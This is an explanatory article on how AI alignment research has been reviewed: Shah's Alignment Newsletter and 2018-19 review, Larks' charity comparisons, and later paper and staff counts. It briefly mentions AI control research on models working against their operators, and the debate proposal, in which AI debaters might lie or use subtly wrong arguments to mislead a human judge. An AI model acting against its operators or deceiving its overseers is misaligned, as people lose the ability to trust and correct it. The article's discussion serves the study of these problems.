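# Field-Wide Reviews of AI Alignment Research: Rohin Shah, Larks and Their Successors

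## Why alignment research needed field-wide reviews

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, reliability and policy. A field-wide review is a periodic text meant to cover all of a research field's recent output, whereas an ordinary survey article covers one question within the field. From 2016 to 2022, two people did much of this reviewing for alignment. Rohin Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter and the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, and a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly literature review that compared charities for donors. Since then, teams have written the main reviews, including the Shallow Reviews.

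Field-wide reviews are a form of field-building, which is work that helps a research field grow or function, such as orienting newcomers, informing funders and keeping shared records. In an established science, journals, textbooks and university courses do much of this as a by-product, but alignment research had very few of them in the late 2010s.

### A literature in many places

Alignment researchers in those years posted much of their work on three linked discussion sites: LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, and the EA Forum, the site of the effective altruism movement. Other work went to the preprint server arXiv or stayed on the websites of the organisations that had funded it. Only a small part reached journals. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, attributed this to a preference for speed and thought it made the field harder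 for newcomers. The field was also young and had no shared paradigm. As evidence of the difficulty, they cited an EA Forum essay titled "How I failed to form views on AI safety".

In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, and the work of compiling it shows how hard the field was to see from outside. They aimed for full coverage only of conventionally formatted work from 17 organisations since 2016, and even for that they had to write to the organisations to ask what was missing. They found papers from elsewhere only by searching older reviews and bibliographies. They selected papers by motive, so they left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI, and they kept some papers that never mention the subject. Nobody could apply that test with a keyword search,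 or without already knowing the researchers.

The trend in the database also depends on whether one counts blog posts. Conventional papers on technical safety fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. With web content included, the total rose from 125 to 161, though Riedel and Deibel called their coverage of blog posts haphazard. So a careful observer at the end of 2020 could not tell whether the field had just grown or shrunk.

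Outsiders also couldn't tell much about a paper's quality from where it was published. In 2026, a group was still setting up a peer-reviewed journal for the field, under the working title *An Alignment Journal*. In a later post on its policies, also headed *An Alignment Journal*, the founders describe the feedback on forum posts and preprints as extremely uneven, with a few pieces getting deep scrutiny while less popular work often gets no expert review.

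### What newcomers and donors need

Someone new to the field needs to know which questions researchers are working on, what positions they hold, and where to start reading. A search engine doesn't help with this until the reader knows the vocabulary, and newcomers still had this problem long after the early reviews. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, published in April 2026, a former quantitative trader described having no clear way to find papers on a particular technique or datasets to reuse. The trader had Anthropic's Claude models find, read and tag the literature, starting from about 350 known papers and following citations outward. This produced a database of close to 4,000 papers, most of which the trader judged insubstantial, though one beginner's judgment deserves limited weight. Experienced readers immediately pointed out in the comments that the method missed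 most forum posts and everything in the online journal Distill, because it followed citations between papers.

A donor instead wants to know which organisation produced what, at what cost, and whether more money would help. Riedel and Deibel built their database partly for donors, and it goes some way towards answering the first question. But they had no better way to credit joint papers than to split them equally between organisations, and they warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Research papers contain hardly any of the information needed to answer the other two questions. Costs have to come from budgets and accounts. Whether more money would help is harder still to judge, because it depends on how long an organisation's existing funds will last, what it would do with more, and whether a larger funder would give less in response.

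### Four formats

Writers have met these needs with four kinds of text, which differ mainly in the unit they are built from.

A running newsletter summarises individual articles soon after they come out. The Alignment Newsletter is the main example. This format suits people already in the field who want to stay current, but a newcomer who subscribes has missed what came before.

The periodic synthesis is organized around questions. Its author waits until a year or two of work has accumulated, then places arguments next to the replies to them. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* linked to over 300 of perhaps 500 available articles. This format best shows newcomers where people disagree, but it is also the hardest to write, because the author has to understand the articles well enough to connect them.

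A list or taxonomy of agendas sorts research into lines of work, each with its own problem, method and reason for expecting it to help. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a recent example, and one of its stated purposes is to show new researchers their options and the existing critiques of each. Each entry took about two hours, so the list is broad rather than deep.

A charity comparison compares each organisation's output with its budget to help donors choose. Larks' series is an example, but each instalment was also a literature review, so the formats mix in practice.

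### The 2022 systematic analysis

Kirchner and colleagues wanted machine-readable data on the whole field. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 preprints, 1,326 pieces from blogs and organisations' sites (479 of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations), 372 other reports, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 582 wiki entries, 23 books and 420 summaries from the Alignment Newsletter. For comparison, they added about 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 AI papers that the alignment preprints cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. To find the preprints, they extended Riedel and Deibel's bibliography with other lists, including the newsletter and Larks' 2021 review, so their systematic study relied partly on reviews that individuals had compiled by hand.

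The combined number of alignment articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that increase must be due to the forum opening in 2018. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60 each.

To sort the articles, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, and then had an algorithm divide the points into five groups. They labelled the groups after looking at who wrote most in each:

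- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- tool alignment, on systems that turn an input into an output, as language models do
- alignment foundations, on formal and conceptual groundwork
- value alignment, on learning human preferences
- AI governance

Applied work on agents and tools tended to go to arXiv, and more theoretical work, here including governance, to the Alignment Forum. A machine-learning researcher who read only preprints would have missed much of the theory.

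Their preprint count fell sharply after 2019, and they suspected that their collection was incomplete. So they trained a classifier to tell alignment preprints from the other AI papers that those preprints cite. Given one of each, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it over arXiv's main AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their cutoff, more than six times the number they had gathered by hand, and the drop disappeared. A classifier that confuses neighbouring papers this often probably let in a fair amount of general AI research, so the growth looks solid but the number of alignment preprints is much less certain.

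The study also did not do a reviewer's work. It grouped similar articles, but Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that articles in the same group did not necessarily share a method or an agenda, and that the choice of five groups was partly subjective. They expected any description of the field to become outdated soon after publication.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later counts mostly cover AI safety as a whole, and they differ by more than a factor of ten depending on what they include.

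The narrowest reviews look at papers accepted by large conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) covers ten, including venues for language processing and AI ethics. Both used a language model to classify every paper by its title and abstract, and neither counted fairness or general reliability as safety. Silva also ran a second model on samples of the papers, and a human reader sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases where the two models disagreed.

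In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a wider definition that includes robustness. They searched twelve conferences by keyword, then used a language model to check the matches. Their total is higher than Silva's even though they had no 2025 data for ICML or NeurIPS. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, has a much wider scope still. ETO trained a model to pick out anything related to AI safety or security from a corpus of hundreds of millions of academic articles.

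People are harder to count than papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the number of full-time staff at organisations that work on AI safety by checking team pages, LinkedIn and published output, then making an intuitive guess.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three conferences, narrow definition | 9 in 2019 | 744 in 2025; 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS |
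| Silva | Papers at ten conferences, narrow definition | 34 in 2020 | 1,282 in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers at twelve conferences, wider definition | none given | 2,874 for 2020–2025, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| ETO | Academic articles, very broad definition | none given | about 45,000 for 2018–2023 |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time equivalent staff | 400 in 2022 | 1,100 in 2025 |

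The conference figures are good evidence that the field has grown, but they are a poor measure of its size because much alignment work never goes to a conference. Judging by conference papers alone, there is almost no research on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. It accounts for two of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found over six years, and for nine of the 2,328 in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

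The staff figure is probably low too. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years rise with each revision, and calculated that the current one might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The reply was that some of the increase came from a change in the model, which now assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since its founding.

Much of the growth in safety research seems to have come from outside safety organisations. Between 2022 and 2025, technical staff at these organisations roughly doubled, from 300 to 600, while safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 48 to 744. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at those conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. A charity comparison goes organisation by organisation, so it misses the growing share of papers by people outside the organisations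 it covers.

This rough estimate of one reviewer's workload assumes a forty-hour week and half an hour per item, about enough for a careful skim. Shah's 500 or so articles, including forum posts, would have taken 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. Silva's 1,282 conference papers for 2025 would take 641 hours, or sixteen weeks, not counting forum posts. The increase is much steeper on Silva's count alone, which had only 34 papers for 2020, or 17 hours of reading. ETO's broad definition covers an average of 7,500 articles a year, which would take about 94 weeks to read.

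## Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter and 2018-19 review

### From a lab reading list to a newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where Rohin Shah was a PhD student. Shah recalls in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that someone at a CHAI seminar proposed that members take turns finding new papers for each other. He was already finding papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. To save his colleagues more time, he gave each link a short summary and a note on who should read the full paper.

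Shah made the newsletter public after a little under two months of internal issues. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers. It had reached about two thirds of that number by August 2018, partly because a tweet from the policy researcher Miles Brundage brought in roughly a hundred people.

Most items had a summary, which Shah wrote so that the article's authors would agree with it, and an opinion, which gave his own view. In 2021 he added that he usually left claims he thought wrong out of the summary, unless they were central to the article. He considered the opinions probably the most important feature. People write papers about ideas they already believe in, often partly to impress, so a reader from another subfield needs the view of someone who didn't do the work. At first the summaries only helped researchers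 decide what to read, but within the year Shah wanted some of them to replace the paper.

The newsletter was built from a public spreadsheet with a row for each article, and Shah thought of it as little more than a log of changes to that spreadsheet. A script turned the new rows into the weekly email. It also caught mistakes, such as an opinion without a summary, and removed the harsher criticism that Shah wrote for CHAI's internal version. Researchers who came across an unfamiliar paper could search the spreadsheet for its title and read the summary first, as Shah himself did a couple of times a week. But the spreadsheet had little from before 2018, and Shah often skipped good work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason, because he found it hard to understand.

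### Costs and doubts

By April 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work. Shah did about 15 of those hours, and two volunteers who had joined in the autumn, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, did the rest. Shah estimated his own total for the year at 700 to 800 hours. This fits the index in his *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), which lists 52 issues for the first year, or 780 hours at 15 hours each.

He would have done about half of this reading and summarizing anyway, so he counted only 300 to 400 hours as extra work. That was still as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including writing the papers. The extra time was also rising, from four or five hours a week when he was new to the field and wanted to read everything to eight to ten as he got less out of each paper.

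Shah was much less sure what the time spent on the newsletter had achieved. He mainly hoped to keep technical researchers informed about subfields other than their own. He also thought the newsletter let newcomers learn without a mentor and improved the reputation of the field and of CHAI. But he got a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He estimated that even if nearly every safety and policy researcher had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. When he looked up 25 random subscribers, he found six researchers with no visible interest in the subject and couldn't identify another five people.

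Shah concluded that the newsletter was probably worth his time, because enough people in the field had thanked him for it. Reputational benefits alone would not have justified the work, and he thought there was a real chance that better information would reverse his verdict. One reply supports his conclusion. A researcher wrote that without the newsletter, they would not have known how to find all the relevant new work. The same researcher attributed the lack of comments to most people reading the newsletter by email. Those readers would never see a comment on the forum version, so there was little point in writing one.

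### Criticism and information cascades

From the start, Shah avoided strongly criticizing any particular piece of research. He expected that about nine times in ten, a bad first impression of a paper would improve once he talked to its authors. He also didn't want to alienate people. He accepted that this made the newsletter less frank and increased the risk of giving a false impression. Disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, but he thought it could happen elsewhere, on the Alignment Forum or in person.

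Another reason for his restraint was the risk of an information cascade, in which many people hold a belief mainly because they see others holding it, although they all got it from one source. Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter. If it contained a mistaken claim, researchers might each pick it up there, notice that their colleagues agreed, and treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

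Shah was not very worried, because the newsletter covered so much that he doubted any single idea could spread widely through it. Some readers would always forget it. He thought only big ideas that he repeated often could spread that way. His best example was his opposition to the older picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole paradigm just because others had, although they might give it too much weight.

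The example is weak evidence. Researchers held the Bostrom and Yudkowsky view before the newsletter existed, so the view's survival shows only that a year of mild disagreement had not changed researchers' minds. Shah's reply also addresses only the newsletter's claims, though its choice of articles could have the same effect. Readers who rely on one person's selection will know and miss the same papers, however critically they read each summary. One commenter suggested having two or more contributors write separate opinions on the same article, but that would not have fixed this problem.

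### The 2018-19 review

Another commenter on the retrospective asked for a higher-level quarterly or yearly summary of the most important papers and trends. Shah said he might write one every 25 issues. Then Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, suggested a full review, and Shah published the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in January 2020.

The review comes in a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300. The short version only gives a sense of the topics. In the long version, Shah tried to present each position in a way its authors would accept, and he put his own opinions in italics. For example, he disagreed with a research agenda on human values whose supporters said people would have to solve its core problems before building powerful AI.

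Shah named no authors or organisations in the text, so that readers could judge arguments without relying on trust in whoever made them. Readers had to follow the link to find out whose argument it was. This gave some protection against deference to famous researchers, though readers still had to trust Shah's selection. Leaving out names also made the review nearly useless to a donor who wanted to compare organisations.

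Shah thought of the literature as a network of related articles and ordered his review to bring out the connections, so the subjects that come first are not necessarily the most important. The format also let him record when an argument had gone unanswered. For example, he reported that two posts had argued that AI abilities will rise continuously rather than jump, and that nobody had given a compelling reply, but he warned that this didn't mean researchers agreed.

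### Amplification, debate and factored cognition

The review's treatment of two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people shows what a synthesis can add to separate summaries.

Iterated amplification starts with an agent that can answer simple questions and alternates between two steps. Amplification makes the agent more capable but slower. For instance, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the agent answer those, and combines the answers. Distillation then trains a new agent to produce the combined answers directly, which is faster but loses some quality. The new agent answers the subquestions in the next round. If each question splits into ten, six rounds approximate the work of a tree of people who break one question into a million small ones.

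In debate, two copies of an AI system argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. At each point the debaters go into the part they disagree about most, so in the same tree of a million questions the judge follows only one six-step path from top to bottom.

Both methods therefore aim at the answer that the whole tree of people would give. They depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that a large enough tree of people, each with limited time and a small piece of the problem, can do any task arbitrarily well. Shah concluded from this that amplification and debate would probably either both work or both fail.

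Sceptics replied that some tasks need one mind to hold a great deal of context, or depend on insights that nobody can break into steps. The tree could get around this by simulating an arbitrary computer program step by step, but then the program might not be aligned. Defenders answered that people in the tree can use a rule of thumb because it works, even if they can't justify it, and that this might cover many supposed insights.

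The hypothesis supports "both fail" better than "both work", because amplification and debate both depend on it but each also needs other conditions to hold, as other parts of the review make clear. Amplification is safe only if the tree knows everything the agent in training knows and stays aligned as a whole, which may not happen even if each of its members is aligned. Debate may fail on questions that are ambiguous or too complex for the debaters to settle. Shah returned to this last weakness a year later, when he gave issue 132 of the newsletter a headline about complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate.

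Experiments on splitting up questions were done for amplification, but they were also evidence about debate. A researcher who read only the papers on debate could easily miss this. Shah connected the two in a few paragraphs of his review.

### What the review left out

Shah wrote about the subjects he had followed and acknowledged the gaps in his coverage. He left out or barely mentioned papers whose main result was a better score on some measure, because there was little to say about them beyond the score. For decision theory, he gave a list of links. For interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, he wrote a few paragraphs on why it would be useful, said he hadn't kept up with the research, and suggested one paper as a starting point.

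The review mentions language models mostly in passing. One sentence in its list of recent AI progress describes OpenAI's GPT-2 and two other models as eerily good at capturing language. Elsewhere the review cites some work on learning people's preferences about text, and notes that GPT-2 might already count as learning from human culture. This emphasis reasonably reflected the field in 2019, when much alignment work concerned agents that learn by trial and error, but it soon became outdated. The newsletter covered GPT-3 later in 2020, and in March 2021 Shah led issue 141 with the case for practising alignment work on large language models.

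### Who used them

The review had some success with newcomers. Shah's 2020 talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, was based largely on it and was meant to help listeners find areas they wanted to explore. Neel Nanda had found the field confusing after spending a year trying to enter it. In *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021), Nanda singled out the review and an interview with Shah among the excellent existing overviews. Nanda's own overview sorted research by the motivation behind it, which Nanda thought was the best way to understand the field. It took about 70 hours and feedback from more than 30 people, but Nanda never finished the planned full sequence.

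In 2021 Shah surveyed the newsletter's readers and got 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. On average, respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5, its regular summaries 4.27 and its opinions 3.95, although Shah had thought the opinions mattered most. They most often said the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. But fewer than 3% of subscribers replied, and people working in the field were overrepresented.

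A broader survey followed in June and July 2022, run by the host of AXRP, a podcast about alignment research. It listed 24 resources, including books, courses, podcasts and Larks' annual review, but not Shah's review. Respondents rated each resource they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 for not at all useful to 4 for extremely useful. Of the 139 people who gave their background, 99 also rated resources. The published results give average ratings and totals, where the total is the average multiplied by the number of raters. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how many people rated the newsletter:

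| Group | Average rating of the newsletter | Total | Implied number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid technical alignment researchers | 3.2 | 19 or less | 6 at most |
| People who spend some time on technical alignment problems | 2.6 | 42 | 16 |
| People trying to enter the field | 2.7 or less | 76 | 28 or more |
| All respondents | 2.5 or less | 117 | 46 or more |

On average, paid researchers rated only AI Safety Camp, a research programme, higher than the newsletter, but at most six of them rated the newsletter. Among people trying to enter the field, its total was second only to the 80,000 Hours podcast's, which suggests that many newcomers read it and found it moderately to very useful. Neither group put it among the resources they would most recommend to newcomers, and both preferred an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the videos of Robert Miles, who also recorded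 the newsletter's audio version. Paid researchers were more willing to recommend the newsletter to each other.

These figures probably overstate how many people in the field read the newsletter, because Shah advertised the survey in it. Even so, the pattern of recommendations fits Shah's 2019 statement that he wrote for technical researchers and did not explain their shared jargon.

### How the newsletter ended

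In August 2019, Shah (2019) reported in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* that the newsletter had a backlog of more than 100 articles and now came out only every other week. More work was appearing, and he had become more optimistic about his own research. He also thought he had become worse at seeing articles from their authors' point of view because he now had firm opinions. He asked for contributors who would each write at least 20 summaries.

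The call worked, and in September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a new publisher to handle production, and optional pay for everyone who helped, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The newsletter became weekly again and took less of Shah's time. He found the contributors easier to train than he had expected.

Earlier that year, a commenter had suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah replied that full-time work would roughly double its length, and that subscribers already didn't read all of it. He could decide whether to include an article in about five minutes, so reading and summarizing took nearly all the time. He thought a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing research than by summarizing everything.

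In April 2021 Shah wrote a second retrospective. Subscriptions had risen to 2,443, but the share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50 percent to 39 percent. The share who clicked on a link had fallen from 10–15 percent to 4 percent, which is about 100 people an issue in both years. Shah thought the click rate had fallen partly because his longer summaries left less need to read the originals.

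By then more than half of the nine other contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah didn't see this as a failure. He could have kept recruiting, but he now wanted a newsletter with fewer articles and fuller explanations. He chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he told readers that the newsletter had become a weaker overview of the field. He also warned them not to treat his selection as a judgment of anyone's work. That warning is relevant to the cascade problem because the newsletter had more readers than ever but reflected fewer points of view.

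Subscriptions kept growing, to over 2,600 in May 2022 according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Shah, who now worked at DeepMind, had published no issues for several months. In July he sent out issue 172, which contained only announcements and job adverts, and apologised in it for the gap. He wrote that he had been busy, but was also a little tired of the newsletter and lacked motivation. He intended to resume but would not promise a weekly issue.

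Issue 173, on DeepMind's recent language models, came out the same month and was the last. The final episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, dated 21 July 2022, is a reading of that issue, and Shah's index still ended with it in November 2025. In 2019 he had planned to keep publishing for three months after any decision to stop, to give readers some stability, but only one issue followed the July apology. He continued to work on alignment, and his forum posts from 2025 are mostly about safety research at Google DeepMind.

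## Larks' annual literature review and charity comparison, 2016 to 2021

Unlike Shah, Larks wrote for people deciding where to give money, and arranged the reviews by organisation. The first of the six yearly editions came out in December 2016. Several charities were working on risks from AI by then, but Larks knew of no attempt to compare them. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had recently reviewed MIRI but had not compared it with any alternative. Larks likened the task to the work of GiveWell, which assesses global health charities, or of a securities analyst.

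### From papers to a donation

Larks began each review by collecting about a year of papers, from one December to the next. Most of the information was public, but Larks also emailed the organisations a few simple questions. Larks listed each paper under its first author's organisation, with a short summary and a judgement.

In 2016 Larks explained that these judgements depended partly on how much a paper added to the understanding of a problem, and partly on replaceability, meaning whether researchers with no concern for safety would have written it anyway. Larks valued technical papers most, because later work can build on them and because they help persuade machine-learning researchers to take safety seriously. By 2021, however, Larks had noticed that non-experts find strategy papers much easier to evaluate than the more important technical ones.

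Larks then compared each organisation's output with its spending. The 2016 shortlist of most valuable work had five items. MIRI produced two of them and shared credit for a third. One of its two was *Logical Induction*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford worked with DeepMind on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The fifth item, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from outside the charities.

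MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but thought that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. Larks decided to donate to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and to give a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which had spent only about $170,000.

Larks did not use a formula to get from those facts to that split. In a later edition, which the donor website Giving Compass excerpted, Larks admitted to having again failed to make choosing charities a science, and to weighing their output against their resources subjectively instead.

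Before publishing, Larks showed drafts to the organisations so that they could correct mistakes. Larks put the donation choice at the end in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that readers could decode it easily but wouldn't read it by accident. Larks strongly recommended that they reach their own conclusions first, which gave some protection against the kind of information cascade that worried Shah.

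### Reserves and funging

An organisation that has done good work may not need another donation. Larks therefore estimated how many years an organisation could run without new money by dividing its cash and promised grants by its budget for the next year.

Charities like large reserves in case donors lose interest. Larks thought donors should want smaller ones, because money in the bank could be put to use now, and because a charity that doesn't have to convince donors has more freedom to set its own direction. As a rule of thumb, Larks was sceptical when a charity asked for money to hold much more than about 18 months of spending. A charity with a year's reserves in December would also have whatever it raised that month, which would leave a margin before the next round of donations.

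The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which became independent of FHI in 2021, is an example. It held about $3.5 million and expected that to last two to three years, which implies spending of roughly $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year. At that rate, it would spend $1.75 million to $2.6 million in eighteen months, so it already had at least $0.9 million more than Larks' rule allowed. GovAI expected the money to run out sooner if it grew faster, but it was not actively asking for donations.

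The 2021 figures for some other organisations varied widely:

| Organisation | Planned spending in 2022 | Cash and pledges | Reserves in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1.75 million | $11 million | about 6 |
| MIRI | $6 million | $30 million | about 5 |
| GCRI | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups | $2 million | $2.4 million | 1.2 |
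| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $2 million | $1.9 million | about 1 |
| AI Safety Support, which coaches people entering the field | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 |

Larks said these numbers were only suggestive. One weakness is that an ambitious plan makes an organisation look short of money. AI Safety Support spent $170,000 in 2021, and at that rate its cash would have lasted two and a half years. The ratio showed that it couldn't yet afford its plan, but donors still had to judge whether the plan was worth funding.

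A donor also has to think about funging, which is when a donation only lets a larger funder give less. Suppose a large funder wants an organisation to have $2 million next year and will make up whatever others don't provide. If someone donates $10,000, the funder gives $10,000 less and the organisation still has $2 million. The donor has in effect paid for whatever the funder does with the money it saved. BERI, for instance, let donors reserve a gift for one research group, but Larks guessed that the funging might be close to total for small donations.

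### The 2016 and 2021 editions

| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate length without references | 7,000 words | 17,000 words |
| Organisations covered | 14 | 31 |
| Works in the reference list | 67 | 117 |
| Organisations that saw a draft | 6 | at least 22 |
| Donation choice | MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to GCRI | the Long-Term Future Fund |

Larks' list of works grew by about three quarters. Over a similar period, 2017 to 2022, Kirchner and colleagues' yearly count of forum articles and preprints rose more than twentyfold. The two measures cover different material, but Larks was almost certainly reading a shrinking share of the field. In the 2021 edition, Larks apologized for missing a lot of good work on the Alignment Forum and warned that the entry on CHAI sampled only a fraction of what that group and its associates produced.

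The demand for small donations had changed too. In 2016, none of the organisations that Larks asked to check the draft said it had enough money. In 2021, MIRI, GovAI, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were not seeking donations from the public, and more of the best research was happening inside companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic.

### The choice in 2021

The decoded 2021 conclusion begins with a warning that Larks had many conflicts of interest, so readers should not treat it as a recommendation. Larks then explained that many of the organisations with the best research were companies or already had the money for their plans, while others disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate them.

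That left the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, small projects and organisations. Larks considered its support for independent safety researchers extremely valuable, and wanted the fund to have enough money that skilled people could rely on its grants for a career. Larks estimated that the fund had granted about $4.96 million in 2021, that 66 percent of this went to work relevant to AI, and that 85 percent went to grants Larks would also have made. BERI would probably have been Larks' second choice.

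Larks had also asked each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Some respondents might have hoped for a grant from the fund, but Larks thought their expected share of any extra money was too small to explain the result.

Larks summarized more than a hundred works to compare research organisations, then gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which would choose on donors' behalf. The donation therefore followed only loosely from the rest of the review. One commenter asked which research organisation Larks would have picked if grantmakers and support organisations were excluded, and thought the answer would help large funders and the fund itself.

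Readers couldn't fully check the choice either. The fund's website was missing 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, which Larks criticized, and Larks relied on drafts that the fund had shared privately. Yet Larks had said that one advantage of the review was that readers could verify most of what it was based on.

### How well the method worked

Larks accepted that judging organisations by past output favours older ones. People who know a new organisation's founders can fund it at first, while donors without such connections wait until it has a record, much as a company raises money from a few specialists before selling shares to the public.

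In 2016 CHAI had just opened with more than $5 million, and Larks decided to wait for results. By 2021 it was producing a great deal of research and had enough money for about six years, so a small donor who followed Larks' advice missed little. Waiting for results would do more harm to a new group without a large backer, which might close before it had any record to judge.

Secrecy was a harder problem, because MIRI didn't publish most of its work in case the results helped people build dangerous AI. Larks saw no good way for donors to respond, since trusting such groups rewards charlatans and refusing to fund them encourages researchers to publish dangerous ideas. Larks had given MIRI's secret programme little credit. This caution proved justified in December 2020, when MIRI announced that the research had been a disappointment and that it was winding the programme down. Larks couldn't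 judge FHI's finances in 2021, because Oxford had temporarily banned FHI from fundraising and FHI could not share the figures.

Larks also missed some public work. A reader pointed out that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 edition mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis it can represent. MIRI had listed it as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. In *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*, Larks explained that the search had prioritised posts by named organisations, and that Diffractor, who wrote the infra-Bayesianism posts, listed no affiliation. The posts also ranked too low in the year's Alignment Forum votes to stand out, and no organisation had put them on its research page.

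MIRI saw a draft of its entry in 2021, but Larks reported that nobody at the organisations contacted had mentioned the posts. The entry discussed only four works because MIRI published so little, so one omission could have noticeably changed a donor's impression of MIRI.

Even when Larks found the right papers, it was hard to tell which ones mattered. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for reading and judging the research instead of counting it, and for drawing conclusions for donors, which is much harder than summarizing. But Flint, who had commented on a draft of the 2016 edition, thought the conclusions depended on an unanswered question about what makes alignment research valuable. Flint's own answer was depth, meaning work that really advances people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Even with years of hindsight, Flint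 found it extremely hard to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had done this, whereas Larks had to judge papers within about a year of their release.

Flint also rejected Larks' account of how the field would succeed. Larks described a "research flywheel" in which interesting problems attract new people, solving the problems brings prestige that attracts more, and the cycle repeats. Flint argued that growth usually makes deep work harder, because most people can't ignore the clutter that a larger field produces. A commenter called Linda replied that people who do deep work often read little of other people's work, and that pressure to publish was the bigger obstacle. Flint clarified that the objection was to recruiting people through prestige, not to helping anyone who already wanted to contribute. Larks had counted a paper's power to attract newcomers in its favour, which would be a mistake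 if Flint was right.

A more explicit calculation would still have been subjective. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee🔹 (2023) asked the EA Forum why donors concerned with humanity's long-run future had nothing like GiveWell. In reply, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated the value of a year's work by an average participant in MATS, a research training programme. Larsen assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1 percent of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it would supply half of what humanity needs to avoid an AI catastrophe. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.01 and dividing by 3,000 gives a reduction in risk of about 1.7 in a million.

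Larsen called the estimate terrible but better than nothing. Another commenter couldn't tell what it meant to supply "half" of the solution. If past research had solved 10 percent of the problem instead of 1 percent, the answer would be ten times as large, and nobody could say which figure was more accurate.

### Influence on donors

Larks, who had done a version of this work for years, also answered Eevee's question. Larks recalled that it had become a huge and somewhat painful task and it was never clear how many people it helped. The posts got many votes on the forum, but so did posts that had taken far less effort, and there was little other feedback.

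Linch, another forum user, asked whether donors had reported benefiting from the reviews or making specific decisions because of them. Larks replied that some had, sometimes years later, but usually without saying how much difference the reviews made. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, though Larks heard about it only long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

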